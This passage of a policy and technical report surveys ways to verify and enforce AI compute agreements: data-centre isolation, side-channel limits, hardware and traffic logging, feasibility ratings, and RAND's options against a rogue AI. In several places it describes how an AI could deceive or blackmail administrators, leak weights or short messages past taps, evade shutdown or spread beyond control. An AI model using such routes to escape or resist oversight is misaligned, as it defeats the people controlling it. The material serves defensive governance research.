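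Seven administrators control the isolation level. Five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. An AI system would have to deceive or blackmail five administrators to free itself or block a shutdown. But three mistaken administrators could apparently order the destruction of the site, since that is the tightest level.

The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system disconnects itself and powers down. This gives an isolated site a form of remote shutdown that does not need an outside network. As with a very short operating licence, a fault in the control link would also stop the machines.

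Guillotine is a workshop proposal with no prototype or measurements, so it does not show how much the detour through the hypervisor would slow a model down. It also needs processors that nobody sells, and it leaves open how to recognise misbehaviour. The hypervisor supplies observations to a detector and acts on the result, but if both the detector and the administrators miss the problem, the isolation never tightens.

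### Accepting a small leak

A treaty verifier may be able to tolerate imperfect isolation. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research non-profit, isolation supports network taps on the declared cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026) examines whether the operator of a monitored site could get data past the taps by another route, and how much. It assumes the site's owner is a covert adversary, willing to cheat only if it can stay hidden.

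MIRI's answer is that a verifier should aim for a leak of no more than a few kilobits per second. The reasoning starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a signal can carry information:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S* and *N* are the strengths of the signal and the noise. A verifier cannot reduce *C* to zero, but can make it very small by weakening the signal and adding noise. For example, limiting a band one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second would require a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

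MIRI proposes isolating a data centre with cheap metal enclosures, filters and deliberate jamming, along with sensors, guards and unannounced inspections. The layers reinforce each other, because an operator who sends a stronger signal to overcome the jamming is more likely to set off a sensor. The verifier could also keep the sensors' true sensitivity secret, so that the operator doesn't know how strong a signal can go undetected. Existing shielded enclosures can weaken the signals they block by a factor of ten billion, but AI racks are harder to enclose because they need openings for air, water, power and cables.

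MIRI estimates that the defensive equipment for a unit of eight racks would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000. That is between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of the cost of the unit itself, which is $32 million at $4 million a rack. MIRI labels the estimate a work in progress, assumes mass production, and found the price of one major component, the power filters, difficult to estimate. Even if the equipment cost ten times the upper figure, it would add less than 5 per cent to the cost of the unit.

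Guards and inspections would add to the cost, possibly by a large amount. Each inspection that took ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of hardware, which is more than the price of the whole eight-rack unit.

The effectiveness of the defences is much less certain than their cost. The study rests on a three-week review of published research, and nobody has built the whole arrangement. MIRI believes it has covered every physical route by which data could leave, but calls this a strong claim and invites others to challenge it. A single missed route could let data bypass the limit. MIRI is also unsure whether even a complete teardown would favour the inspector over a state that hides hardware well. It expects governments would want to build and red-team a prototype before relying on the design.

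To show why a small leak might be tolerable, MIRI takes a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, each stored in 8 bits:

70 billion × 8 = 560 billion bits

560 billion bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years.

The limit would have to apply to the whole site, because if 100 units could each leak 5 kilobits per second at the same time, they would leak the same model in about 13 days.

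A bandwidth cap that stops bulk transfers still lets short messages through. The table shows how long different things would take to send at 5 kilobits per second.

| What leaves the site | Size in bits | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.05 seconds |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | 5 seconds |
| 10 megabytes of source code | 80 million | 4.4 hours |
| A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters | 560 billion | 3.5 years |
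| A model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters | 8 trillion | 51 years |

MIRI considers a few kilobits per second useless for the usual way of training one model across many machines, and "borderline useless" for secretly running a model across several sites. A cap that low may be enough for a treaty that limits large training runs, but it often would not be enough to protect secrets. RAND noted in 2024 that a model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer could memorise it and take it out. The cap also does little to contain a rogue AI system, which might need to send only a few sentences to get help from somebody outside.

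### What NIST's draft asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Guo and Tomlinson's analysis in July 2026 as a first draft of its Special Publication 800-239, and took comments until 25 September. The draft is meant as groundwork for later security guidelines. It divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, management and access. Users and outside data come in through the access zone.

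Guo and Tomlinson recommend stronger protection for the access zone, thorough monitoring and logging, and constant identity checks on users and devices, backed by security hardware. They also recommend human approval for critical actions, workflows that survive hardware faults, and security planning from the start of a project. Only the advice on the access zone deals mainly with isolation. There, they treat the gateway that handles requests to AI models as a chokepoint, and say operators should monitor it closely and log both the requests and the models' responses.

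The draft does not require an air gap. It mentions in passing that operators sometimes need physical air-gapping to keep training data clean and legally compliant. It also notes that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but gives no figure. An operator could therefore follow the draft and still have a permanent, fast connection to the internet.

Guo and Tomlinson identify two connections that an isolation plan could easily miss. One is the link between data centres that train a model together, which attackers could intercept. The other is the management network, which connects to a small separate computer inside each server. Administrators use this computer to restart and reconfigure the server remotely, even when its main operating system is not running. If outsiders can still reach the management network, cutting the main connection does not isolate the site.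 *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, likewise recommends isolating management networks and giving them the highest level of protection.

FAI also explains the limits of a chokepoint at the entrance. Most traffic in a training cluster passes between the AI chips, at volumes that make the usual inspection tools much less useful. A guarded gateway would therefore show what crosses the boundary but very little of what happens inside. FAI adds that, except at classified sites, current data centre standards rarely require adequate protection against stray signals from equipment.

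NIST has left the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate project. That division of work is reasonable for an ordinary data centre, but those areas include most of the ways in and out that remain once a data centre is air-gapped.

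## Designs for recording what AI hardware does

Isolation limits what can leave a data centre, but an inspector needs a record to know what the machines inside are doing. Designers have proposed making this record in the AI chip itself, in a second processor beside it, or on the cables around it. Recording on the cables requires the least trust in the chip but misses any work that never crosses a cable.

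### Counters inside the chip

The H100 already records how many floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI work, it performs, along with its instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. Regulators could use such totals to apply rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Ansari points out that regulators still depend on the developers' own figures.

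Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest way to check those figures but also the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari would therefore use them only for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate. Petrie's embedded security blocks, which use up an allowance with each operation, could also work as a meter, but only on new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop trustworthy on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

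Even a perfect counter measures only the number of operations, which can be the same for a climate simulation and a forbidden training run. MIRI considers such totals too coarse for most rules that an AI agreement might contain. The hardest violation in its analysis is an operator secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which might not change the totals.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

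The guarantee processor can record much more, because all the AI chip's traffic passes through it and it can also read part of the chip's internal state. Petrie and colleagues want it to sign and encrypt what it records, so that an operator could prove a particular claim about a computing job without showing the verifier the model or the data. Ansari adds that it could total the operations in a training run without counting any twice.

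To falsify this record, an operator would have to break into the sealed enclosure or find a flaw in the processor. The processor's manufacturer could also have built in a flaw. Existing chips could use the full version only if technicians added the hardware to machines already in service. Petrie and Aarne also consider versions that change only firmware or software, but these would put the record back inside the machine the inspector distrusts.

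### Snapshots of a model in training

Another approach is to record which model a chip was training. It grew out of proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling disputes over who owns a model. The developer keeps a transcript of the training: the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Somebody who stole only the finished model would not have this history. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a verifier checks a transcript:

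1. Confirm that the starting weights look random.
2. Choose several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Start from the first checkpoint in each pair and repeat the recorded training steps.
4. Accept the transcript if the result is close enough to the second checkpoint.

The last step requires the distance ‖*W* − *W*′‖ between the recorded checkpoint *W* and the recomputed checkpoint *W*′ to be less than a small tolerance ε. The verifier repeats only a few segments, so the check takes much less computation than the original training. However, other researchers later passed the original test with false transcripts.

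Shavit adapted the idea to treaties and regulation by adding a record on the chip. At random moments, the firmware would briefly pause the chip's work, copy the model weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and save a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. The operator and inspectors would check the transcript on a small air-gapped cluster that both trust, so the inspectors would never see the model.

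The hash stops the operator from later claiming that a different model was on the chip. Inspectors also need only one chip from a forbidden run to expose it. Suppose a rule bans training runs above 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and an operator with 100,000 H100s trains a model for twice that amount. The part over the limit takes about 115,000 chip-days. To finish it in 30 days, the operator must use about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will hold evidence. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.6 per cent chance of exposing the run, and for 63 chips the chance is

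1 − (1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 90 per cent.

Shavit's own calculation gives 771 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer chips. If the limit were the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would need to examine more than 24,000 of the 100,000 chips every year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough to find a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, among 10 million chips faster than the H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

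Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's firmware protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. A chip maker that colluded with the operator could also write firmware with a hidden way to disable the logging. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Some chips would have to be exempt because the firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other scientific computing.

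The transcripts are a bigger problem because the developer could fake them. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop a thief who lacks the real transcript, but a developer has it and might spend more than the original training cost to fake another. Shavit left a secure check as an open problem. One suggestion was to make developers commit to their data and settings by logging a hash of them before training starts. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and nobody knows that data in advance.

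### Fingerprinting the traffic

The main 2026 proposals record traffic on the cables without modifying the chips, so they could work with existing hardware from any manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) had already included a layer of network taps. Naci Cankaya, now at MIRI, is the first or only named author of the fingerprinting paper, the research note on taps, MIRI's system overview and the main study of recomputation. As with Petrie's shutdown designs, agreement between these works is therefore not independent confirmation.

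*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for the links between a cluster and the outside world. MIRI's overview adds the later checks. Together they would handle a customer's question and the model's answer as follows:

1. **Capture.** The question enters and the answer leaves through the gateway, along with all the cluster's other outside traffic. The gateway usually sits at a point where the encryption used on the internet has already come off.
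2. **Cleaning.** Network packets have address and timing details that an operator could use to hide a message. The gateway overwrites the details that can safely change and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. When it needs random values, the operator and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result.
3. **Hashing.** The gateway hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator an identical copy of this signal. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else is going out.
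4. **Storage.** The operator keeps the contents and a list of which hashes belong to which work. Both parties keep the hashes.
5. **Challenge.** At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
6. **Recomputation.** The operator enters the matching contents into an isolated auditing facility inside the data centre. At least three computers, one each from the operator, the verifier and a third party, check the contents against the hashes and run the declared work again. They then screen it for forbidden uses.
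7. **Disclosure.** If the computers agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves, and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

An operator who cannot produce contents that match a challenged hash fails the check outright. If the contents match but the recomputation gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. MIRI wants the parties to agree in advance how to investigate such mismatches, because a cheating operator could blame every failure on a malfunction, and a verifier who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

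The number of challenges does not need to grow with the size of the data centre. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges will find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

If only one record in a million is false, the same number of challenges has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a false one. Random sampling therefore works well for exposing large undeclared projects but is unlikely to find a single dangerous conversation.

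### Why hashes protect secrets

Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the original data. In this design every hash is 256 bits long, so its length does not reveal whether it represents one sentence or a year of traffic.

This protection fails if the contents are easy to guess. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If the gateway hashed each token separately, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and match each hash to its token. The fingerprinting paper calculates that one specialised chip could recover meaningful passages of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

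The operator has to store a lot of data. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of packaging around each token, a year's output is

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes.

The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and more efficient packaging and compression could greatly reduce the cost.

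### Traffic that bypasses the taps

The scheme works only if the taps cover every path out of the cluster. If an operator has another path, such as a hidden radio or a disk that somebody carries out, the log can be accurate and still omit the forbidden work. The operator would still pass every challenge, because the verifier can only challenge traffic that the taps recorded. The log therefore depends on the guards, inspections and side-channel defences in MIRI's isolation design.

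Taps on outside links are meant to stop the operator from getting useful results out of the building, but they cannot directly detect secret work whose results stay inside. MIRI suggests comparing the declared work with the hardware's capacity, since chips fully occupied with verified work have no capacity left for other work.

It also proposes an optional memory challenge. A verifier's device would request randomly chosen pieces of the data a server is supposed to hold, and time the responses. Fetching the data from another machine should take measurably longer. The device could also fill all the memory with random data and check that it is still there, which would leave no room for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks.

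### What taps would cost

Taps on the outside links look very cheap. nacicankaya estimates that a standard unit of 256 H100-class chips would send out about 0.77 gigabits per second when answering customers at full capacity. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Materials for taps that could handle 100 times that traffic would cost $885,000, mostly for 150 reconfigurable chips to do the hashing. That is just under 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

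This figure excludes the guards, the auditing facility and the storage, so a working verification system would cost more. The storage estimate alone is about 25 times higher, for half as many chips. The amount of traffic is also a guess, because researchers have not published measurements of everything that crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre. The allowance of 100 times is meant to cover this uncertainty.

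Taps on internal links would add an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the data centre's cost, depending on which links the verifier chose. They could reveal work that never leaves the building, but they would have to handle far more traffic. The links from one 256-chip unit to the others can carry about 205 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times what the unit sends to customers. Recording all of that is impractical, so nacicankaya proposes fitting splitters to every link and recording one link at a time, chosen at random, so that the operator never knows which data the verifier will capture.

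Internal links also tolerate very little interference. Training slows down if the taps add delay, and a splitter takes some of the light from fibres that may have little to spare. Copper cables, which connect chips within many racks, cannot be split passively. Tapping them would need special electronics, help from suppliers and at least a year of preparation. The problem is growing as manufacturers connect more chips with copper. In Google's optical systems, one group can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a company could complete a leading training run without any traffic crossing a tap between groups.

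### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation works best if the same work always gives exactly the same result, because even a tiny difference produces a different hash. But AI models can give slightly different numbers when they repeat a task.

The differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is handling together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

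Verifiers could accept answers that are close enough, but an operator could then hide information in the permitted differences. The fingerprinting paper estimates that a good statistical check still leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

This rate assumes the worst case, in which the operator runs every chip at full capacity and controls all the output. At that rate, the operator could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The rate is about 8,000 times the 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example of a tolerable leak, so strong physical isolation would achieve little if the recomputation were only approximate.

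In two studies, the differences were largely predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran widely used AI software on rented Nvidia chips and got identical results every time the conditions were the same. Separate A100 chips from two cloud companies also gave identical results. The only source of randomness was a software routine that some models with compressed weights use, and using a different routine avoided it. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-search systems, also found that repeated runs were identical but that changing the batch size could change the results. The change was about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and up to 0.03 in one 8-bit format.

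An operator who wants the verifier to be able to reproduce an answer must therefore record:

- the type of chip;
- the exact model weights;
- how the chips divided the work;
- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size at every step.

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and it adds just one whole number per step to the log.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and copies every rounding step of the Nvidia hardware. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it exactly reproduced the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 for one of the two main types of layer. For the other, more complex type, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test with 4,000 tokens. Checking 3,200 typical exchanges a day with a much larger model would take about three high-end server processors for the arithmetic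 alone. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply that by at least ten, to 30 or more processors.

This is the strongest experimental result behind any of the logging designs, but it covers only finished models running on Nvidia chips. Most leading models have a more complicated structure than Qwen3-4B, with many specialised parts, only some of which run at a time. Cankaya found that several models of this kind also gave identical results when run again, but has not extended the emulator to them. Training adds calculations, some of which use the kind of routine that caused the randomness. Developers can replace those routines, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, already does.

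Another solution is to write software whose results do not depend on batch size. Cankaya reports that a version from the US company Thinking Machines Lab reduced output by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek says the slowdown in its V4 model is minimal. Such software simplifies the log but removes one way to detect hidden work. With ordinary software, extra work secretly added to a batch could change the rounding of the declared answers. This does not always happen, because Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting how a model reads its input once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

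Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing facility. They let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. They are still slow. In one demonstration that MIRI cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Researchers also have to work out how to include an AI chip's exact rounding in such a proof.

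### Drawings, code and devices

The components are at very different stages of development. Some devices in the table are already on sale, but their makers designed them for other purposes.

| Component | Stage | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 performance counters | Device | In every chip, but accessible through firmware |
| Tamper-resistant on-chip meter | Drawing | No working prototype |
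| Guarantee processor that records work | Drawing | A prototype that measures power use, but no complete system |
| Proof-of-learning | Working code | Researchers have got false transcripts past the original version |
| Shavit's snapshots and inspections | Drawing | A high-level design with unsolved parts |
| Ordinary network taps | Device | The German stock exchange uses 60 to record trading traffic |
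| Packet cleaning | Device | A Rice University prototype that assumes one trusted owner |
| Secure Gateway Device | Drawing | A small simulation in the programming language Python |
| Random sampling of internal links | Drawing | The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether splitters would work |
| Memory challenges | Early experiments | First memory-wiping tests by Amodo Design |
| Auditing facility | Drawing | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads |
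| Exact recomputation | Working code | An emulator tested on one small model |

The stock exchange is a useful precedent because some traders have reasons to hide what they do, and regulators need complete records. But the regulator does not have to prove to traders that its taps leak nothing, whereas the gateway has to satisfy both sides. The simulated gateway also handled only about 39 megabits per second. On the paper's pessimistic assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. Commercial taps already reach such speeds, so building the gateway in hardware and dividing the traffic among several devices would probably close the gap.

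## How experts rate the feasibility of each mechanism

Nobody has built most of these designs, so researchers have had to judge how close each one is to working. Ansari reviewed governance proposals published from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering research, and sorted 20 mechanisms into four tiers. The tiers follow technology readiness levels, a standard scale from 1 (an idea) to 9 (proven in use):

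- **Currently deployable** (levels 7 to 9): working prototypes or products exist.
- **Near-term** (4 to 6): engineering work remains, but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D** (2 to 3): the idea is plausible, but there is no working prototype.
- **Speculative** (1): there is no clear way to build it.

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the feasibility of each mechanism as High, Medium or Low. High means no technological hurdles remain. Medium means real-world use would take significant effort. Low means no functional prototype exists and important details are still undefined.

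Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use the ratings High, Medium and Low, but define them differently. High means that "the world basically knows how to do this". Medium means that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce the missing innovation in a year. Low means that the mechanism is either technically very difficult or politically intractable. They also estimate how many years each mechanism would take to design and introduce, assuming governments are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

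In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) record which policies appear in eight proposals for international AI agreements, then ask how small a site can be before enforcement stops working. They do not rate readiness. The last column of the table gives their count of the proposals that include each mechanism, which measures its popularity rather than its feasibility.

| Mechanism | Ansari | Barnett and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Koopmanschap and Barten: proposals out of 8 |
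| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip shutdown | Requires R&D; remote version politically speculative | Low if built into the chip; High if applied at the data centre | Licences on existing chips: Medium, 1–3 years | Kill switches: 4; offline licences: 3 |
| Data-centre shutdown | Cutting power: no entry; suspending cloud accounts: currently deployable | High, for data-centre controls in general | Unplugging the site: High, under 1 year | No count |
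| Isolation (network limits only) | Outside the chip: near-term; inside it: speculative | High, for data-centre controls in general | High, under 1 year | 5 |
| Chip metering | Requires R&D | Low, for hardware mechanisms in general | Guarantee processor that could do it: Medium, 2–5 years | On-chip checks: 4 |
| Monitoring from outside the chip | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if not | High, for data-centre controls in general | Patterns checked by an inspector: High, under 2 years; utilisation alone: Medium, under 1 year | Off-chip checks: 4 |
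| Location tracking | Software: near-term; tamper-resistant hardware: requires R&D | Hardware-based: Low | Timed signals: High, 2–4 years; GPS: Medium, 2–4 years | Location registers: 7 |

Neither Ansari nor Barnett and colleagues rated an air gap, so the isolation row shows ratings for the closest mechanism, limits on network traffic. Five of the six entries from Barnett and colleagues come from just two ratings, High for controls at the data centre and Low for mechanisms built into the hardware. Their High rating explicitly includes chip kill switches, so chip shutdown is rated both High and Low.

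Experts generally rate measures that act on the whole building as more feasible than measures inside the chip. Ansari considers this a problem for treaties because the mechanisms that are ready now mostly provide monitoring or administrative control, while those a treaty would most need (chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches) still require R&D.

### Why the ratings for location tracking differ

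The ratings for location tracking range from Low to High. Aaron Scher helped write both the Low and the High ratings, so the difference probably does not come from a disagreement about the technology.

The High rating is for a method based on timing. A server sends a coded challenge to the chip, and the chip sends back a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. More servers in other places narrow down the location. Ansari's near-term rating is for the software form of the same method. It relies on a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

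Scher and Thiergart think that chip makers could easily add a location check. They are less sure that current chips can protect the secret key that signs the replies, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If new chips are needed, replacing the old ones will take years. They therefore rate the method's difficulty as High, but estimate that it would take two to four years.

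Barnett and colleagues rated a different version, which relies on secure hardware such as flexHEG, and they asked whether a prototype existed. Ansari largely agrees with them on that version, placing tamper-resistant hardware versions in the "requires R&D" tier, whose definition is close to their Low rating. The Low rating may also be partly out of date, because Tee and Happel have since presented a working prototype that recognises individual chips.

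Which rating to use depends on the adversary. An export official trying to catch ordinary smugglers can reasonably plan around the near-term rating, if the dispute between lawmakers and the chip industry over tracking allows it. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars on cheating. The Low rating is the safer guide for planning against that kind of adversary.

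### Ratings with conditions attached

Scher and Thiergart rate licences on existing chips Medium, but they think such licences are very unlikely to hold out against a state, and suggest adding security cameras or similar safeguards. Their rating therefore applies to chips in a building that inspectors can enter, and is little guide to whether a licence could control a smuggled chip in an unknown place.

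Scher and Thiergart estimate that a guarantee processor would take two to five years. Ansari cites an estimate for on-chip mechanisms that totals five and a half to eight years, including widespread deployment. Much of the difference is probably because Scher and Thiergart assume an emergency effort, and because technicians could add a separate processor to chips already in use.

Ansari rates workload classification, which infers what chips are doing from measurements such as power draw and network use, as near-term even when the operator is trying to evade it. That rating should mean that no fundamental research remains. It looks generous, because Ansari also reports that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion.

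Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the simplest measurements. They think an operator could disguise training as ordinary use at around 20 per cent extra cost, which a state could easily afford. They give their High rating to a stricter method, in which an inspector reads the operator's code, records the power draw and network traffic of approved work, and later watches for departures from that pattern. This makes deception harder, but the operator has to reveal some of its most sensitive secrets.

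Scher and Thiergart propose limiting networks by putting chips in groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links would have enough capacity for a model's text answers but not for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart believe operators could introduce this within a year using modified network equipment, cameras and inspections.

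Ansari is less confident that such limits would remain useful, because startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart also accept that new training methods may defeat the limits. Their High rating covers only how easy the limits are to build, not whether they will remain useful.

### Few raters and shared sources

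Five people, four of them at MIRI, produced all the ratings in the table. Scher and Thiergart thank the other two MIRI raters, Peter Barnett and David Abecassis, for discussion or feedback. Ansari cites the Low rating from Barnett and colleagues when placing chip metering in the "requires R&D" tier, so those two ratings are not independent.

The raters also rely on the same few design studies, mainly those by Petrie, CNAS and RAND, and Brass and Aarne's work on location. Scher and Thiergart also thank Petrie. Scher is the lead author of two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and one of those two is the source of the system of controls they assess.

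The raters did not build the mechanisms or try to break them, so their ratings are not tests. Barnett and colleagues call their grades "preliminary best estimates", and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of theirs. The ratings still show where informed people expect the hard engineering problems to be, which helps in deciding what to test first. They do not measure how often a licence check would stop a chip by mistake, or how long an enclosure would withstand attack by a state laboratory.

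The High rating for unplugging a data centre depends on somebody also disconnecting the backup power supply, which can keep a site running after it loses grid power.

### Finding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable once every AI chip is in a monitored building, because the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. They do not assess legal or commercial barriers. Their main concern is with chips outside those buildings, which become harder to find as sites get smaller:

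- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Satellites can usually find it.
- A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.
- A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling outside.

The limit of 10,000 is based on a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose data-centre classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that someone trying to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed.

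Ownership records help, but they leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

This matters most in an emergency, because a site large enough to run a dangerous model may be too small to recognise in satellite images.

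### Political will

The estimates from Scher and Thiergart depend on strong political will. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study of the prospects for government action. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds, and they could revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers.

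The panel was not very optimistic about the feasibility of any category, and by the end it had become more sceptical about most of them. Its members favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

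The study covered legal and policy measures, and its main findings do not mention shutdown hardware, air gaps or activity logs, so it adds no technical rating to the table. It does suggest that a compulsory lock on AI chips would face political obstacles even if engineers could build one, and that the determination Scher and Thiergart assume was a long way off in early 2025.

The findings may be dated, because the panel met more than a year before the OpenAI incident and the kill-switch bill of July 2026. Romanosky and colleagues also concluded that progress might depend on individual states, and California has since begun to study a kill switch of its own.

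### Once a system has spread

All the shutdown ratings assume that the authorities know which hardware to stop. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) reported that researchers still did not know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. Barnett and colleagues had suggested studying extreme measures, such as shutting down parts of the power grid or using electromagnetic weapons, for a system that has spread to personal computers.

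Four months later, RAND assessed some of these measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The paper considers three options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. It lists what would have to be true for each option to work, but does not assign readiness levels.

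Exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth would create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer assumes that each explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the number needed would be

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Nobody can reliably predict the damage from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse without setting one off. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

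A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer considers physically disconnecting all of it impossible in the time available. Interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic might be more practical, but it would require control over many organisations at once, and a capable AI might find its own routes. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

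The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Some would spread through computers and use up the capacity it needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. A tool independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape human control, while a strictly limited one might fail to stop it. The tools' main advantage would be open access to whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power.

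An AI system would have to be extremely capable to justify the damage from any of the three options, and that capability would help it survive them. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary but concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world. Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis and planning joint responses with other countries. If the authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer considers it better to cut power to a group of data centres, or even a whole region, than to use a nuclear pulse.

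## Laboratory tests of workload detection

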